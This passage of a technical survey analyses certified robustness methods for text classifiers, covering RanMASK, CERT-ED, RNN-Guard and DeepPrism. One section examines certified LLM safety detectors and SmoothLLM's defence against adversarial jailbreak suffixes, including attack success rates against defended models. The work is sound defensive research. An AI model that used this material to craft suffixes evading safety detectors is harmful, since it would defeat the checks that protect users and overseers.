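Huang, Marchant and colleagues also compare the methods by the number of altered texts each one certifies, and report that CERT-ED certifies up to $10^{10}$ times as many for the same accuracy on satirical news. Small differences in radius can produce ratios this large, because raising the budget by one multiplies the count by millions. At 95%, CERT-ED's median radius on these texts is 8 and RanMASK's is 7, and this difference accounts for most of the gap of almost $10^8$ between their median counts. On spam at 90%, where both medians are 6, CERT-ED's count is only about 15 times as large. CERT-ED's more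 important advantage is that its certificate still holds when a word is inserted or deleted.

Both methods were also more accurate than an ordinary network under attack. At 90%, accuracy on film reviews under TextFooler was 53.0% for RanMASK and 54.0% for CERT-ED, compared with 8.0% without smoothing. Other results from these tests are less informative, because an attack that ran for more than ten minutes counted as a failure. On satirical news, CERT-ED's accuracy was 93.2% both before and after Clare, an attack that can insert words, because every attempt timed out.

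The time limit also affects the comparison between the two methods. Clare reduced accuracy on news topics to 67.9% for CERT-ED but only to 77.3% for RanMASK, although only CERT-ED has a proof against insertions. CERT-ED deletes words where RanMASK masks them, so its damaged copies are shorter and it runs faster. Clare therefore made about twice as many queries to it within the limit.

### Certificates for language-model safety detectors

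Like CluCERT, recent work by Chen and colleagues applies random sampling to a large language model. They certify a safety detector, a language model instructed to label a request harmful or safe. They either mask each token with probability $\beta$ or replace it with a random token from the vocabulary. Another model can restore the damaged text before the detector reads it, so the detector needs no training on such text.

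With masking, the bound on the share of copies labelled harmful is again $p-(1-\beta^k)$ after $k$ replacements. Chen and colleagues' smoothed detector rejects a request if at least 0.0046% of its copies (about one in 22,000) look harmful, rather than requiring a majority. This resembles erase-and-check, which rejects a request if a single copy is flagged.

The low threshold allows changes to be certified with only 10% of the tokens masked. A majority vote could not certify any changes at this masking rate, because a changed token stays visible in 90% of the copies. With the low threshold, the detector must flag 90.005% of the clean copies to certify one change, 99.005% for two, 99.905% for three and 99.995% for four, and it cannot certify five.

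The table gives average certified radii for 50 short harmful requests, using a million copies of each. The bottom row is measured in changed characters instead of tokens, because it is for the kind of damage used by SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence.

| Random damage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Limit set by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 2.12 |
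| Random tokens | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1.02 | 2.12 |
| Random characters | 3.84 | 3.16 | 3.24 | 2.25 | 4.04 |

The last column gives an estimate of the largest radius that makes sense. If removing $K$ tokens makes a request harmless, a correct detector should change its answer after $K$ replacements, so its radius cannot exceed $K-1$. Chen and colleagues estimated $K$ for each request themselves. By this estimate, GPT-4o is close to the limit, and its radius is small mainly because the requests are short.

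A detector can exceed this limit only by flagging text that is no longer harmful. Random masking hides all $K$ tokens in a fraction $\beta^K$ of the copies. If the detector correctly leaves those copies unflagged, $p$ is at most $1-\beta^K$, and the bound after $K$ replacements is zero or less.

These radii depend heavily on the threshold. In six representative settings, raising it to 10% or 50% reduced the average radius to zero. Chen and colleagues chose the low threshold by checking the detector on ordinary prompts, but they caution that this check is not an independent estimate of how often the detector would reject safe requests. Without an independent estimate, it is hard to judge whether the detectors are usable at the low threshold.

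Sampling a million copies per request requires a million runs of the detector, and using only 10,000 would lower the average radius with masking from 1.64 to 1.39 in the same settings. The 99% confidence level applies to each request separately. If the errors were independent and each had the full 1% probability, the chance that all 50 estimates were valid would be about 60%.

Longer requests reveal another limit on the certified radius. Chen and colleagues repeated each request up to five times and certified the results with Llama 3. Five repetitions raised the limit set by meaning from 2.12 to 14.60 tokens, but the average certified radius reached only 3.88 with 10% masking and 6.84 with 25%. Even a unanimous vote could certify at most 4 and 7 tokens at these settings. Heavier masking raises this maximum but hides more of the request, and it lowered the average radius for unrepeated requests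 from 1.82 to 1.44.

### What the suffix radius covers

The suffix radius of 6.41 tokens for Llama 3 comes from a separate test. Chen and colleagues added 20 repetitions of a padding string to the end of each request and replaced each token after the first ten with probability 25%. The radius counts only token replacements after those first ten tokens.

This does not guarantee protection against every added suffix of up to six tokens. That would require a guarantee that holds for every length up to six, because attackers choose how long a suffix to add. Chen and colleagues state that their radius does not certify the length of an arbitrary suffix, and that their certificates do not cover insertions or deletions.

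More damage makes the suffix radius larger. With masking, it rises from 3.87 at 10% to 6.57 at 25% and 12.35 at 50%. At 100%, the detector sees only the first ten tokens and the radius becomes infinite, because nothing the attacker does after them can affect the answer. Chen and colleagues warn that an infinite radius can be misleading, since even a short suffix may change what a request means. For example, a suffix could turn a harmful request into a question about why it is dangerous, but a detector with an infinite radius would still have to reject the question.

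Chen and colleagues also attacked language models protected by random damage, using 20-token suffixes and full access to the defence. The models still refused 62% to 88% of the requests, while the refusal rates of most defences without randomness fell to nearly 0%. They consider the rates for the random defences loose upper bounds, because randomness makes it harder to search for a successful attack. Twenty tokens is well beyond the certified radii, so the true robustness of the random defences at that length remains unknown.

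### SmoothLLM and its assumption

SmoothLLM randomly changes a share of the characters in each of several copies of a prompt, runs the language model on the copies and takes a majority vote on whether the responses are harmful. Its original guarantee assumes that an attack suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed. The guarantee depends on how fragile the attacker's suffix is, not on the clean text's vote.

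Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption with two existing attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna, both with 7 billion parameters. The success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it did not drop abruptly to zero. For one attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

$$\text{success rate}(k)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013,$$

which levels off at 1.3%. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ characters of its suffix have changed. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives back the original assumption.

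To apply this, they work out how often the random changes reach the suffix. If a prompt has $m$ characters, the suffix has $m_S$ of them and SmoothLLM changes $M$ in total, the probability $\alpha$ that one copy defeats the attack satisfies

$$\alpha\ \geq\ (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)}\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\Big/\binom{m}{M}.$$

The sum is the probability that at least $k$ of the changed characters fall in the suffix. In the paper's example, an organisation wants to stop such attacks at least 95% of the time and sets $\varepsilon=0.05$. The fitted curve drops below 5% at $k=6$. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24. At least six changes fall in the suffix with probability 97.8%, so $\alpha$ is at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929.

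Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest that ten copies are typically enough. By their formula, three copies would fail 1.4% of the time and ten about 0.002% of the time.

The 99.998% figure requires $\varepsilon$ to hold for the particular suffix under test, which a success rate averaged over many suffixes does not guarantee. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive any random change and the rest always fail once six characters change. The average success rate is still 5%, but the vote never stops the resistant suffixes, however many copies it uses. The defence then stops at most 95% of attacks.

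The calculation also assumes that attackers do not adapt to SmoothLLM's random changes. An attacker who chose suffixes that resist these changes would raise $\varepsilon$, and a value measured on older attacks would no longer apply. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the assumption needs testing on other attacks and models, where the fitted curves may not hold.

The result is therefore a prediction about attacks that resemble those already measured, not a certificate like those the other methods give. RanMASK, CERT-ED and the detectors of Chen and colleagues require no assumption about which words the attacker chooses, because they compute each radius from the votes on the text itself.

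## Which inputs stay protected when several positions change

Certified accuracy is a share of the test inputs, and which inputs make up that share can depend on the perturbation budget. When every position can change, an input that barely withstood a single change may remain robust while one that seemed much safer fails.

### Three inputs that swap places

Consider three invented inputs with additive margins, so that changing a position lowers the margin by a fixed cost whatever else has changed.

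| Input | Cost of each change | Clean margin | After the worst change | After the worst three | After all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 at each of 3 positions | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.45 at one position, 0.01 at three others | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.1 at each of 30 positions | 2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | −1.0 |

After the worst single change, input C looks safest and input B looks weakest. But B is the only one that keeps its class when all positions may change. A fails after three changes, and C fails after 21.

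Let $m$ be the clean margin and let $c_1\geq c_2\geq\dots\geq c_T$ be the costs in order of size. An attack succeeds only if it makes the margin negative, so an additive input is safe against $k$ changes exactly when

$$c_1+c_2+\dots+c_k\leq m.$$

A certificate against changes at any one position depends only on the margin and the largest effect a single position can have on it, while a certificate against changes at all positions depends on the margin and the sum of those effects.

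The same reversal appears in certified radii. Suppose the margin reduction from changing each position grows in proportion to the radius. If one position may change, the radius can grow by a factor of $m/c_1$ before the class flips, which is 20 for C, 2.5 for A and 1.1 for B. If all positions may change, the factor is the margin divided by the total reduction, which is 1.04 for B, 0.83 for A and 0.67 for C. Allowing all positions to change instead of one divides C's radius by 30 but B's by only 1.07.

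Du and colleagues treat the word with the smallest certified radius as the most sensitive, and use its radius for the whole sentence. In their toxic comment of 17 words, the radii ran from 0.0178 for "stupid" to 0.0564 for "page". If the margin were linear and these radii exact, the radius for changing all 17 words at once would be between 0.0011 and 0.0029, depending on the other 15 radii. That is 6 to 16 times smaller than 0.0178, the comment's radius when only one word changes.

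### Length and margin in measured results

Few experiments show which inputs lose their protection. Zhang and colleagues do not break down RNN-Guard's results by length or clean margin. The clearest figures on length come from DeepPrism, a verifier for LSTMs that Lin, Chen and colleagues present in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2026). Like other verifiers, DeepPrism encloses the product of a gate and a content value between two planes. It fits the planes together to keep the volume and surface area of the solid between them small, whereas PROVER, by Ryou and colleagues, fits each plane separately.

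The table gives the percentage of handwritten digits that three verifiers certified when every pixel could shift by 0.012. The LSTMs had one layer and 32 hidden units.

| Pieces per image | RNN-Guard's verifier | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 7 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

Cutting an image into more pieces does not increase the number of altered images available to the attacker, because the limit applies to each pixel. The drop from the first row to the second may partly reflect a real difference in robustness, since the rows describe two different networks. But the three figures within a row describe the same network. If DeepPrism is sound, at least 53% of the digits are robust in the seven-piece network, and RNN-Guard's verifier fails to certify most of them.

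Extra computation can also certify inputs that seemed unprotected. For a two-layer LSTM at a radius of 0.020, DeepPrism certified 7% of digits when it divided each region under the planes into two rectangles and 64% when it used sixteen. The average time rose from 17 to 38 seconds. At a radius of 0.005, both versions certified 97%. A low certified accuracy is therefore least informative about the network at large radii.

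Lin and colleagues also tested film reviews, but the RNN-Guard column in those results is unreliable. Its first five accuracies (51, 39, 27, 11 and 0) are identical to those in their table for spoken digits, which looks like a copying error. The other two columns don't have this problem. At a radius of 0.05, PROVER certified 77% of reviews and DeepPrism 84%. At 0.07, PROVER certified 48% and DeepPrism 59%.

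Lin and Hong also tested the effect of sequence length on the unsplit bounds. They raised the radius to at most 0.1 and counted how many of 50 digits the bounds failed to certify at some radius. For LSTMs with 32 units, the bounds failed on 16 digits when the network read each image whole, 34 when it read two pieces, and all 50 when it read four or seven. The attacker gains from the extra pieces here because the limit on Euclidean distance applies to each piece separately, so with seven pieces the whole image can move $\sqrt7\approx2.6$ times as far as with one.

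Texts of similar length can differ in how many changes they withstand. CERT-ED's median certified budget at 90% deletion was three times as large for spam as for film reviews of about the same length. The sentiment of a review can depend on a single word, whereas Huang and colleagues note that detecting fake news usually relies on features spread across the text. In the additive example, B is like the review and C is like the fake news. Randomized smoothing with a small budget favours texts like C, whose class is still recognisable when most words are missing.

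None of these experiments sorts certified inputs by clean margin. The nearest evidence comes from Jia and colleagues, who observed that their certified network's remaining errors under attack were mostly on reviews where its confidence had been low from the start. This fits the idea that a larger margin helps, but inputs A and C show that a larger margin isn't enough if the combined effect of the changes exceeds it.

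### Six ways to train a recurrent network

Training can change both the margins and the costs. Zhang and colleagues compared six training methods, testing each network against shifts at every position:

- Normal training includes no defence.
- AT-FGSM and AT-PGD are forms of adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered by a gradient attack. FGSM takes one large step, while PGD takes several smaller ones.
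- POPQORN+ and Cert-RNN train on bounds for one changed position. Zhang and colleagues made POPQORN+ themselves by adapting POPQORN for training.
- RNN-Guard trains on bounds for changes at every position, mixed with the ordinary loss.

The experiments used plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs with 32 or 64 hidden units. All three types were trained on film reviews, the plain networks also on toxic comments, and the LSTMs and GRUs also on Yelp reviews. In both training and testing, every coordinate of every embedding could shift by 0.03 for reviews and by 0.05 for toxic comments. The toxic-comment results appear right beside the Yelp results and are easy to mistake for them.

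The next table covers the plain network with 32 units on film reviews. The PGD column gives accuracy under the same kind of attack AT-PGD uses in training. The last column is for AdaptiveAutoAttack, a tool that searches combinations of attack algorithms, settings and loss functions for one that works well against the given network.

| Training | Clean | Certified | Under PGD | Under adaptive attack |
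|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75.00% | 0.00% | 26.46% | 6.25% |
| AT-FGSM | 73.92% | 3.27% | 50.89% | 20.47% |
| AT-PGD | 73.41% | 49.82% | 67.00% | 29.54% |
| POPQORN+ | 76.01% | 0.02% | 4.45% | 2.21% |
| Cert-RNN | 76.29% | 0.00% | 1.69% | 0.60% |
| RNN-Guard | 67.58% | 65.29% | 65.68% | 61.37% |

RNN-Guard had the highest certified accuracy for all twelve combinations of network and dataset, exceeding the next-best method by 15.47 to 67.65 percentage points. Some advantage is expected, because RNN-Guard trains the network to have tight bounds under the same verifier that measures certified accuracy.

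The differences are smaller under attack. Under PGD, AT-PGD beat RNN-Guard in eight of the twelve combinations, including all four on Yelp. Zhang and colleagues argue that this does not make the AT-PGD networks more robust, and the results under the adaptive attack support their argument. That attack cut the accuracy of the AT-PGD network in the table from 67.00% to 29.54%. RNN-Guard did best in all eight combinations tested under the adaptive attack, but there are no adaptive results for Yelp because those runs timed out.

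RNN-Guard's lead depends greatly on the measure for the LSTM with 32 units on film reviews:

| Training | Certified | Under PGD | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-FGSM | 1.00% | 62.23% | 54.26% |
| AT-PGD | 0.65% | 62.14% | 46.89% |
| RNN-Guard | 65.29% | 67.61% | 56.80% |

AT-PGD's certified accuracy is 0.65%, far below its accuracy under PGD. If the adaptive attack stayed within the stated radius, it lowers the upper limit on AT-PGD's robust accuracy to 46.89%, which still leaves a wide range. RNN-Guard leads AT-FGSM by 64 points in certified accuracy but by only 2.5 points under the adaptive attack, so most of the certified lead could reflect what the verifier can prove rather than a difference in robustness.

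### Why one-position training may backfire

The plain network in the first table was 26.46% accurate under PGD after normal training, but only 4.45% after one-position training with POPQORN+ and 1.69% with Cert-RNN. POPQORN+ did worse than normal training under PGD in ten of twelve combinations, and Cert-RNN did worse in all six where its training finished. The exceptions for POPQORN+ were the smaller LSTM and GRU on Yelp, where it gained 3.0 and 0.9 points.

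Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results to these methods' focus on one changed position, since defending several is harder. This would explain why the methods didn't help, but not why they made results worse.

One possible explanation is that one-position training leads a network to spread its reliance over many words. Suppose a network can reach a margin of 1 by relying either on one word, where a change lowers the margin by 0.9, or on ten words, where each change lowers it by 0.2. The worst single change leaves a margin of 0.1 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so one-position training favours the second. Changing all the words leaves 0.1 in the first case and −1 in the second. The training would then turn inputs like B into inputs like C. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how these reductions were distributed across words, so this remains a guess.

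The comparison also includes no earlier method that trains on bounds for every position, such as the interval training of Jia and colleagues. POPQORN's formulas cover changes at every position too, so an all-position version of POPQORN+ was possible. Without either baseline, the experiment can't separate the benefit of training against changes at every position from the benefit of RNN-Guard's tighter bounds.

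### Certified accuracies that are too high

If the certificates are sound, certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack for the same network, inputs and radius. In the first table, it does for two networks. RNN-Guard's network has a certified accuracy of 65.29% but an accuracy of 61.37% under the adaptive attack, and AT-PGD's has a certified accuracy of 49.82% but an accuracy of 29.54% under the same attack.

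Zhang and colleagues report both figures for 46 trained networks. The certified figure is higher for 13 of them, including all eight trained with RNN-Guard.

| Network trained with RNN-Guard | Certified | Under adaptive attack | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, plain, 32 units | 65.29% | 61.37% | 3.9 |
| Film reviews, plain, 64 units | 64.05% | 62.12% | 1.9 |
| Film reviews, LSTM, 32 units | 65.29% | 56.80% | 8.5 |
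| Film reviews, LSTM, 64 units | 63.85% | 55.89% | 8.0 |
| Film reviews, GRU, 32 units | 64.58% | 57.94% | 6.6 |
| Film reviews, GRU, 64 units | 64.97% | 58.85% | 6.1 |
| Toxic comments, plain, 32 units | 76.41% | 36.56% | 39.9 |
| Toxic comments, plain, 64 units | 78.48% | 42.96% | 35.5 |

The preprint's main text does not mention the conflict. It gives the radius as 0.03 when discussing the adaptive results for film reviews, and states that the other settings are the same as in the earlier experiments.

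The adaptive attack may have used only half of the toxic comments, but that cannot explain the gap. The certified percentages correspond to whole numbers of inputs out of 2,560, while the attack percentages, if cut off after two decimals, fit whole numbers out of 1,280. For the 32-unit network, the verifier certified 1,956 of the 2,560 comments and left 604 uncertified. Even if all 604 were among the 1,280 attacked, the other 676 would be certified, so accuracy under attack would be at least 52.8%, but the reported figure is 36.56%.

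The adaptive attack may also have gone beyond the stated radius. Zhang and colleagues had to customise the tool for their data and could have made a mistake in the limits. In that case, the certificates could be valid and the adaptive figures would be too low. The attack may instead have run on separately trained copies of the networks, which would make the two figures incomparable. A third possibility is that the verifier's code is unsound, so the certified figures are not lower bounds. The formula for InterZono's box has a misprint that would cause this if it were also in the code, but there is no evidence that it is.

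The PGD results don't show whether the verifier is sound. Accuracy under PGD is at least as high as certified accuracy for every network, as it should be, but a weak attack can easily miss the inputs that would reveal an unsound verifier. A direct test would be to take a certified input that the adaptive attack broke, check that each coordinate stayed within its limit, and run the altered input through the same network.

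That test requires the trained networks and the code, and the preprint links to neither. The preprint's public record lists a single version, dated 17 April 2023, and no journal reference. Lin and Hong wrongly cite RNN-Guard as a 2021 conference paper by other authors. The DeepPrism experiments ran RNN-Guard's verifier on other networks and did not repeat its training. The training results therefore come from one set of experiments, which has not been replicated and contains an unexplained contradiction. They are reasonable evidence that RNN-Guard's networks resisted attacks at every position better than networks from one-position training, which did far worse under both attacks. The certified percentages need checking.

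### What all-position training costs

On film reviews, RNN-Guard lowered clean accuracy by more than 7 points for both plain networks, but by at most 1.7 points for the LSTMs and GRUs. On Yelp, it lowered clean accuracy by 6.5 to 7.8 points for the four networks. On toxic comments, the smaller plain network lost 1.2 points and the larger one lost nothing. Zhang and colleagues call the decline acceptable and point to similar losses from robust training on images.

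Whether it is acceptable depends on how often someone attacks. Suppose attackers target a random share $a$ of the inputs, and every error costs the same. With the adaptive figures for the plain 32-unit network on film reviews, RNN-Guard has the higher overall accuracy when

$$67.58(1-a)+61.37a>75.00(1-a)+6.25a,$$

which means that $a$ must be above about 12%. For the 32-unit LSTM, where the clean loss is only 1.3 points, the threshold falls to about 5%. But if the alternative is the same LSTM trained with AT-FGSM, it rises to about 43%, because AT-FGSM has better clean accuracy and nearly the same accuracy under the adaptive attack. These thresholds are only as reliable as the adaptive figures, and they give no value to having a proof.

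The training time for one pass through the data also varies widely:

| Network and data | Normal | AT-PGD | Cert-RNN | RNN-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 32 units, film reviews | 3.7 s | 45.7 s | 245.1 s | 40.7 s |
| LSTM, 32 units, film reviews | 9.4 s | 2.5 min | 4.0 h | 58 min |
| LSTM, 32 units, Yelp | 2.3 min | 42 min | failed | 12.8 h |

Training with RNN-Guard takes about as long as with AT-PGD for the small plain network, but about 23 times as long for the LSTM on film reviews. RNN-Guard is faster than Cert-RNN, which ran out of time or memory on several larger networks. Once trained, the network classifies a text as quickly as any other of its size.

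### Do attackers change every position?

An attacker can plausibly alter every position in a recording or a series of sensor readings. Background noise reaches every frame of a recording, so a certificate for one altered frame would cover very little of what can go wrong. Ryou and colleagues derived bounds for the processing that turns raw sound into the network's input, so a proof can start from the sound itself. In Lin and colleagues' experiments on spoken digits, DeepPrism certified 97% of recordings against a disturbance of −100 dB and 72% against a louder one of −80 dB. On a harder task with 35 spoken commands, it certified 46% and 3% at the same two levels.

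Text is different because most attackers can't shift embeddings. Customers of a commercial text service can only send text, which the service converts into vectors itself. Zhang and colleagues chose embedding shifts because a continuous region is easy for a verifier to describe. Their guarantee covers tiny shifts at every position, including many that no text could produce, but it may not cover replacing a single word with an ordinary synonym.

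A certificate for word swaps at every position avoids the mismatch between shifts and words, but it may be stricter than is useful. Input C fails only after 21 of 30 positions change, yet an all-position verifier rejects it along with input A, which fails after three. If a reader would notice 21 altered words, or if that many swaps would change the text's meaning, a certificate for up to 20 changes would be enough. Training for fewer swaps can also preserve more clean accuracy. ARC's network for two swaps had a clean accuracy almost ten points higher than the interval-trained network for swaps at every position.

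Choosing the budget is difficult because attacks vary widely in how many words they change. Many successful attacks on short film reviews change only one or two words, which favours a small budget. But the attack on misinformation classifiers described earlier changed about 95 words in its longest texts, far more than the median budgets that RanMASK and CERT-ED certified. An all-position certificate does not require the defender to guess how many words an attacker will change. For a defender who cannot set a credible limit, this is the strongest reason to use one despite its drawbacks.

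Huang and colleagues note that attackers may have little incentive to fool a classifier of film reviews or news topics, so they also tested spam and unreliable news. Of the three datasets in the RNN-Guard comparison, toxic comments is the one where someone would most plausibly want to evade the classifier, and it also has the largest gap between certified and adaptive figures.

Even a certificate for every position does not cover every rewriting of a text. RNN-Guard and the interval methods of Jia and colleagues keep the number and order of positions fixed. If an attacker inserts a word near the beginning, every later word shifts by one position, and the new text usually lies outside the certified set. Huang and colleagues also describe attacks that paraphrase whole sentences, often using a language model. These attacks can change the length, the order and most of the words at once while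 keeping the meaning.
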